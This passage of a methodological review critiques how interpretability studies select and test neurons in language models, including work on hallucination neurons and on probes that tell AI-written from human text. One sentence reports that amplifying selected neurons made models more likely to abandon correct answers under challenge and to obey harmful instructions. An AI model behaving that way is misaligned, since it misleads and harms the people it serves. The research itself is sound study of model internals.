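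It is also unclear how many of the steered neurons were among the best predictors of false answers. For the main detection results, the researchers ranked neurons by the individual AUROC of their raw activation, but the paper describes the steered neurons as those with the highest contribution scores, $c_i$. When the researchers ranked neurons by both kinds of value, the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons. A better test would steer exactly the neurons that the probe used and compare the effect with that of steering a few hundred matched random sets.

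### Changing a probe's answer and changing the output

An intervention tests the network only if the network runs with the edited activations. Blicharz and Grunwald's patching experiments on telling AI-written text from human writing do not meet this condition, because they edited BERT's stored hidden states and gave them to a fixed linear probe. In the hidden states of a human text, they replaced the 53 to 92 selected coordinates, out of 9,216, with those of a random AI text of the same type, such as a news article or a review. They then counted how often the probe changed its answer to "AI".

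| AI text from | Answers changed, selected | Answers changed, random | Accuracy, all coordinates | Accuracy lost by ablating the selected ones | Accuracy with only stable ones intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.23% | 0.08% | 98.8% | 0.03 points | 96.8% |
| GPT-2 | 3.13% | 0.32% | 95.9% | 0.11 points | 87.7% |
| MPT | 1.52% | 0.14% | 97.2% | 0.05 points | 89.7% |
| Mistral | 1.73% | 0.12% | 97.1% | 0.10 points | 92.5% |
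| LLaMA | 1.07% | 0.11% | 98.6% | 0.11 points | 94.9% |
| Cohere | 8.15% | 0.79% | 90.5% | 1.06 points | 82.1% |

Patching the selected coordinates rarely changed the answer, but it did so 10 to 16 times as often as patching random ones. The last column shows the result of mean-ablating all but the 45 to 62 most consistently selected coordinates. Against a guessing baseline of 50%, these coordinates have a sufficiency of 79 to 96%. The necessity of the selected sets is at most about 3%. The backup pair had the same combination of high sufficiency and low necessity, but here it is spread over thousands of coordinates.

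The results describe the probe, however, and not BERT. Changing a stored value in layer 3 has no effect on the stored values in layer 4, as it would if BERT ran again. The effect of patching also follows directly from the probe's coefficients, since the log-odds change by

$$\sum_{i \in S} \beta_i\,\big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big).$$

Coordinates selected because they help predict the label will almost certainly move this sum more than random ones. The 20 random sets also matched the selected coordinates only in number, not in how they were spread across layers. For four of the six sources, 30 to 36% of the consistently selected coordinates were in the last layer, compared with about 8% of a random set. Testing whether BERT uses these coordinates would require editing it while it runs and measuring the effect on its behavior. It isn't obvious which behavior to measure, because this BERT wasn't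 trained to detect AI text.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) edits a running model and measures the effect on both a probe and the model's output. The model reads a statement from a personality questionnaire and has to name which of five traits it describes. The researchers raised the neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their values and lowered those for the correct trait to the 1st percentile. When they edited the top 30% of neurons in one layer, the probe's answer changed to the target trait in over 80% of cases for some traits.

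The effect on the model's own answers was much smaller. The researchers edited 30% of the neurons in the whole model, or about 138,000, and reached success rates of up to roughly 50%. Editing a single layer had almost no effect. Antverg and Belinkov found a similar gap between probing and output in multilingual BERT.

Such a large edit also puts the model in an unnatural state. Each trait has only 12 statements, so the 99th percentile of a neuron's values is close to its highest value across them. The edit sets a great many neurons near their maximum at once, which no statement would do.

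The study reports no comparison with random neurons for its interventions, and such a comparison could change the conclusion. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce, and when the researchers aimed for other traits, the answer often became Extraversion. They suggest that the neurons for different traits overlap. But a disturbance that made the model always answer "Extraversion" would score 100% for that trait without involving any concept neurons. Editing the same number of random neurons in each layer, by the same amount, would show how often the answer becomes Extraversion when the neurons are chosen at random.

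## Checking whether the set is stable and the only one

A set of neurons can predict a concept well, beat hundreds of random sets, and still be one of many sets that do equally well, usually because some neurons are close substitutes for others. Random sets rarely include such substitutes, so researchers have to look for them directly.

### Removing and swapping members

The quickest check is to remove each neuron in turn and retrain the probe. This shows whether any neuron can be dropped, but not whether one outside the set would do the same job. The next check is to swap each neuron for the one outside the set whose activations correlate with it most strongly. In the earlier example with neurons A, B and C, where B is nearly a copy of A, the best pair is A and C. Removing A lowers accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but swapping it for B lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points, so the probe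 needs either A or a neuron like it.

A high correlation alone doesn't prove that a neuron is a substitute. If a chosen neuron has a correlation of *q* with the label and *r* with another neuron, the other neuron's correlation with the label can be anywhere in the range

$$rq \pm \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-q^2)}.$$

With *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.7, this range is −0.15 to 0.99, so the other neuron could be useless or nearly perfect. With *r* = 0.95, it is 0.32 to 0.82. The researcher therefore has to swap in the other neuron and retrain the probe. The 20 neurons most correlated with each member of the set are worth trying, which takes 100 probes for a set of five.

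Swapping one neuron for another misses cases where two or three neurons together replace one. To find these, the researcher can remove all the chosen neurons from the pool and repeat the search. If the second set scores about as well as the first, the first is not the only one.

### Repeating the selection

Bootstrap resampling shows how much the chosen set depends on the particular training examples. The researcher resamples the training data *B* times, repeats the selection each time, and averages the Jaccard similarity over all pairs of the resulting sets:

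$$\bar J = \frac{2}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

Suppose three resamples give the sets {A, C, D}, {B, C, D} and {A, C, E}. The first and second sets share two of their four distinct neurons, so their similarity is 0.5. The same is true of the first and third. The second and third share only C out of five distinct neurons, so their similarity is 0.2. The mean similarity is 0.4.

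But A and B are near-copies. If we count them as one neuron, the three similarities become 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the mean rises to 0.67. Much of the apparent instability came from the choice between A and B, which hardly affects the probe.

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) warns that comparing selected sets can mislead when variables are highly correlated. In its example with four variables, the first and third have a correlation of 0.974, and the second and fourth 0.994. If one resample selects the first two variables and another selects the last two, the sets have a Jaccard similarity of zero, although they contain almost the same information. The paper recommends continuous measures of similarity. One simple option is to predict each neuron in one set from all the neurons in the other and average the R² values. In the example, this gives 0.97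 if the two correlated pairs are uncorrelated with each other.

Low Jaccard similarity between the resampled sets can mean that the selection is fitting noise or that it is choosing among equally good neurons. If the sets all score well on held-out data, the second explanation is more likely.

### Comparing penalties and datasets

Changing the penalty can also help a researcher detect near-copies. L1 tends to keep one copy, while a squared (L2) penalty spreads the coefficient over all of them, so the two can rank neurons very differently. Suppose five copies share a signal with a total coefficient of 1.0, and a sixth neuron has a separate signal with a coefficient of 0.5. L1 may give one copy the full 1.0 and rank it first, while L2 gives each copy 0.2 and ranks the sixth neuron first.

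The researcher takes the *k* neurons with the largest L2 coefficients and counts how many are in the L1 set. Little overlap suggests redundancy, but it is weaker evidence than a successful swap because the overlap also depends on the strength of each penalty and the scale of the activations.

The last check is to select neurons separately on two datasets for the same concept and count how many appear in both sets. The hypergeometric test gives the probability of sharing at least *s* neurons if the selections were random draws. For sets of *m* and *n* neurons from a pool of *N*, it is

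$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ shared}) = \sum_{j \ge s} \frac{\binom{m}{j}\binom{N-m}{n-j}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

For example, suppose two datasets give sets of five and four neurons from a pool of 20, and the sets share three. Of the 4,845 possible sets of four, 10 × 15 = 150 share exactly three neurons with the first set and 5 share four, so the probability that a random set of four shares at least three is 155/4,845, or 0.032.

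In a real network the pool is so large that even a little overlap is extremely improbable under this test. The result depends heavily on which neurons had a realistic chance of selection, as these probabilities for sets of ten and eight that share four neurons show:

| Neurons with a realistic chance of selection | Probability of sharing at least four |
|---|---|
| 348,160 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
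| 100 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 0.23 |

Besides favouring active neurons, a selection method may favour neurons that track something the datasets have in common, such as answer length. This shared influence can make a whole group of correlated neurons likely to be selected in both datasets. Rejecting the hypothesis that the neurons were drawn uniformly at random doesn't rule this out. A stricter comparison replaces each selected neuron with a random one that has similar activity and a similar correlation with the shared influences, then counts the overlap again.

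### The claim about hallucination neurons

A recent dispute about hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, involves nearly all of these checks. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than one neuron in 1,000 can predict whether a language model is hallucinating. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions, and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without refusing. They measured each neuron's contribution to its MLP block's output on the answer tokens, trained an L1 probe on all the model's neurons, and called those with positive coefficients "H-Neurons". In Gemma 3 4B, about 35 of the 348,160 neurons were H-Neurons.

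The paper compares the selected neurons with the same number of random neurons in six models on four sets of questions. The selected neurons were more accurate in 23 of the 24 comparisons, by 7 to 38 percentage points. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the selected neurons scored 43.1% and the random neurons 50.6%. The paper gives only one random score for each comparison, with no measure of spread.

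The paper also claims that the neurons affect behaviour. The researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. For each increase of 1 in the factor, this compliance rose by an average of about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. The researchers did not scale random neurons for comparison. The paper also claims that the neurons arise in pre-training, because the same probes worked on the models before instruction tuning.

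None of this requires the set to be the only one. But Gao and colleagues wanted a set "comprehensive enough to capture the full signal driving hallucinations", and L1 is poorly suited to that goal because it tends to leave out neurons that closely duplicate the ones it selects. They also chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed, so the size of the set depends on that performance as well as on how many neurons carry the signal.

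### An audit of the claim

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the selection with a modified procedure and checked the resulting sets. They tested Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, MedGemma 4B, on general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions from web searches (NQ-Open). L1 selected two to nine of the 348,160 neurons, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.61 to 0.97.

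These are the results for Gemma:

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons selected | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| AUROC | 0.811 | 0.974 | 0.628 |
| Selected neurons with a correlate above 0.7 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Mean Jaccard similarity, five resamples | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons also top-ranked by L2 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 4 |

(The checks on TriviaQA used a second run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.)

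Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron outside the set. That makes substitutes likely, but as the earlier formula shows, a correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence that the other neuron predicts hallucinations. The researchers also divided each neuron's contribution by the size of the block's whole output, which may inflate the correlations because the values for all the neurons in the layer rise together when that output is small. The audit didn't swap neurons for their correlates, which would have tested substitution directly.

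The Jaccard similarities are easier to interpret as numbers of shared neurons. If the resampled sets were about as large as the original ones, any two would typically share six or seven of ten neurons for TriviaQA, six or seven of eight for BioASQ, and two or three of four for NQ-Open. This overlap is far greater than chance, since two random sets of ten would almost never share even one neuron. The selections therefore reflect a real signal, but a substantial part of each set changes with the sample.

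Cavus and colleagues treat a similarity below 0.7 as a warning, though they acknowledge that this and their other cut-offs are guidelines based on judgement. The cut-off is stricter for small sets. Two sets of ten that share nine neurons have a similarity of 0.82, while two sets of four that share three have only 0.60. A set of four can therefore avoid the warning only if most resamples produce the same four neurons.

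Five resamples are also too few to estimate how often each neuron is selected. If a neuron's true selection rate is 60%, the standard error of the estimate is 22 percentage points with five resamples and 5 points with 100.

TriviaQA and BioASQ shared only four neurons, for a Jaccard similarity of 4/14, or 0.29. This overlap is highly significant under the uniform test (p = 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷), but the p-value rises to 0.003 if only 100 neurons had a realistic chance of selection, as the first row of the earlier table shows. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none.

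The probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ without sharing any neurons with the BioASQ set. So the same information must be available from different neurons, which is good evidence against a unique set. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected for Gemma on both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and for MedGemma on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further experiments but don't claim that it uniquely encodes hallucination, since it may only be a representative of a group of correlated neurons.

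### Whether the audit replicates the original

The audit reports that its detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but it compares two different quantities. Its gap of 0.311 on TriviaQA is an AUROC minus the chance level of 0.5, while the original gap of 0.149 is the accuracy of the selected neurons minus that of random neurons. The audit also attributes the original gaps to a different model family, but they match Gao and colleagues' figures for Gemma 3 4B.

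A fairer comparison uses the accuracy of probes trained on TriviaQA in both studies. Gao and colleagues tested on equal numbers of true and false answers, so their accuracy is comparable to the audit's balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight:

| Tested on | Original | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 71.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 70.7% | 65.3% |

The audit's probes did worse on two of the three datasets, though they used about a quarter as many neurons. The labels also differed, because Gao and colleagues excluded refusals from the training examples of wrong answers, while the audit counted them as incorrect. The audit's probes may therefore partly detect "I don't know" responses. The audit confirms that a few neurons can predict these labels, but it didn't test random neurons as predictors, so it doesn't show that the chosen ones do better.

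### The intervention result

Cavus and colleagues also suppressed the selected neurons and compared the model's accuracy with that under normal operation and with random neurons from the same layers suppressed. They used 500 questions and five random seeds:

| Intervention | Gemma on TriviaQA | MedGemma on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
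| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons suppressed | 0.482 | 0.504 |

They used McNemar's test to compare suppressing the selected neurons with doing nothing, and report p-values below 0.001 for Gemma and of 0.026 for MedGemma. They conclude that the selected neurons have an effect beyond that of random ones, but the test doesn't compare selected neurons with random ones.

For Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.024, and suppressing random ones lowered it by 0.014, more than half as much. The difference of 0.010 is five questions out of 500. If the two interventions led to different results on 5% of the questions, the standard error of that difference would also be about 0.010. The paper gives no interval for the random result.

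For MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 0.018, twice the drop from suppressing the selected ones. As the paper states, suppressing random neurons did not reproduce the drop, but the increase shows that arbitrary edits can change accuracy by more than that drop.

The p-values may be too small. For Gemma, a net loss of 12 correct answers out of 500 gives a p-value below 0.001 only if no wrong answer became correct, so the test probably pools all five seeds. Accuracy would vary by about 0.022 between independent samples of 500 questions, but the reported variation between seeds is only 0.003 to 0.004. All five seeds therefore probably used the same questions. If the test treats the five results for each question as independent, it overstates the evidence.

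Accuracy fell both when Cavus and colleagues suppressed the selected neurons and when they doubled them, so there is also little sign of control in a particular direction. We would expect the same result from general damage to the model. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test other abilities and can't rule this out.

A direct comparison with a few hundred random sets would show whether the selected neurons are special (see "Testing whether the network uses the chosen neurons"). Sets of close correlates, which Cavus and colleagues propose for future work, would be an even more informative control.

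The paper concludes that the neurons can be used to detect hallucination and have a causal effect, but that hallucination is not located only in these neurons. The evidence for detection and against uniqueness is fairly strong, but the evidence for an effect specific to these neurons is much weaker than the paper suggests.

### Other studies of the same neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found similar instability with five other models and six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. They trained each L1 probe with five random seeds. Across 60 experiments, the mean Jaccard similarity between the selected sets was 0.467, so two sets of equal size would share about 64% of their neurons. They call this moderate agreement and take it as evidence of a genuine signal. That is reasonable, but about a third of each set still depended on the seed.

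Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons, because their probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. However, they kept the coefficients fixed across subjects, so the same neurons might have worked with new coefficients. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions. Reversing its predictions would give 0.790, which suggests that these neurons carry information about errors on moral questions, but with the opposite sign. Some of the test sets were very small, so part of this could be chance. Keeping the neurons and retraining the probe, as *NeuroActiSep* does, is a better test of whether neurons transfer.

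Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the selected neurons in three models, using 200 held-out questions per subject. Setting them to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), and random neurons had almost no effect. They interpret the neurons as markers of hallucination that don't control it. Gao and colleagues measured compliance instead of factual accuracy, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

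In medical models, Vankadaru and colleagues compared the best 50 neurons at the end of the prompt with the best 50 at the first generated token. The two lists shared an average of 0.4 to 3 neurons, depending on the model. Yet the overall pattern of activity was similar at both positions. Centred kernel alignment, which measures how much inputs with similar activations at one position also have similar activations at the other, was between 0.86 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

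They conclude that the model represents the same information with different neurons at different positions. That may be right, but a single direction accounts for 48 to 77% of the variance in these layers, so almost any two large groups of neurons might look similar on this measure. Comparing random groups of neurons in the same way would show how much of the similarity is specific to hallucination.

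### What to report instead of one set

If several sets do equally well, a researcher can report how often each neuron is selected across resamples. *NeuroActiSep* does something similar when it combines the rankings from three parts of its data. It orders neurons first by the number of parts in which they reached the top group, then by their average score. The paper calls the resulting neurons "efficient coordinates" for a compact probe, not the only neurons that carry the information.

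Selection frequencies are misleading when neurons have close substitutes. If L1 selects one of five near-copies in every resample, each copy is selected only about 20% of the time. A weaker neuron without copies might be selected 60% of the time and appear more important. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, call this problem "vote splitting" and prove that it can cause strong but correlated features to rank below weaker ones.

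Their remedy is to group correlated features and count how often the selection includes any member of the group. The five copies would then have a combined frequency of 100%. A researcher could report this as "one neuron from this group of five, in every resample" and list the members. The result depends on how the researcher forms the groups, so they should fix the rule in advance and check that a slightly different cut-off gives similar groups. Swapping members within each group then shows whether they are interchangeable.

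Groups can't describe every substitution, because two neurons may together replace a third that correlates only weakly with each of them. A more complete report lists every set that scores within a stated margin of the best one. In the example with A, B and C, a margin of two percentage points gives two pairs, A with C and B with C. The claim would then be that the probe needs C and either A or B.

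Listing every set that scores within a chosen margin of the best is feasible only if the pool of neurons is small or an exact solver can collect near-optimal sets. The margin should reflect the uncertainty in the difference between two sets' scores, for example one standard error from a paired bootstrap. If thousands of sets fall within it, the researcher can report how many there are, which neurons appear in all of them and which appear in none.

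Yan and colleagues take a similar approach to the reverse problem of finding the concept that best describes a neuron. They repeat the search on bootstrap samples and return a set of candidate concepts, with a guarantee on the probability that it includes the true one. Such a guarantee would be harder to define for sets of neurons, because there may be no single true set when neurons are interchangeable. A list of near-equal sets avoids that problem, since each set only has to score within the margin on the data tested.
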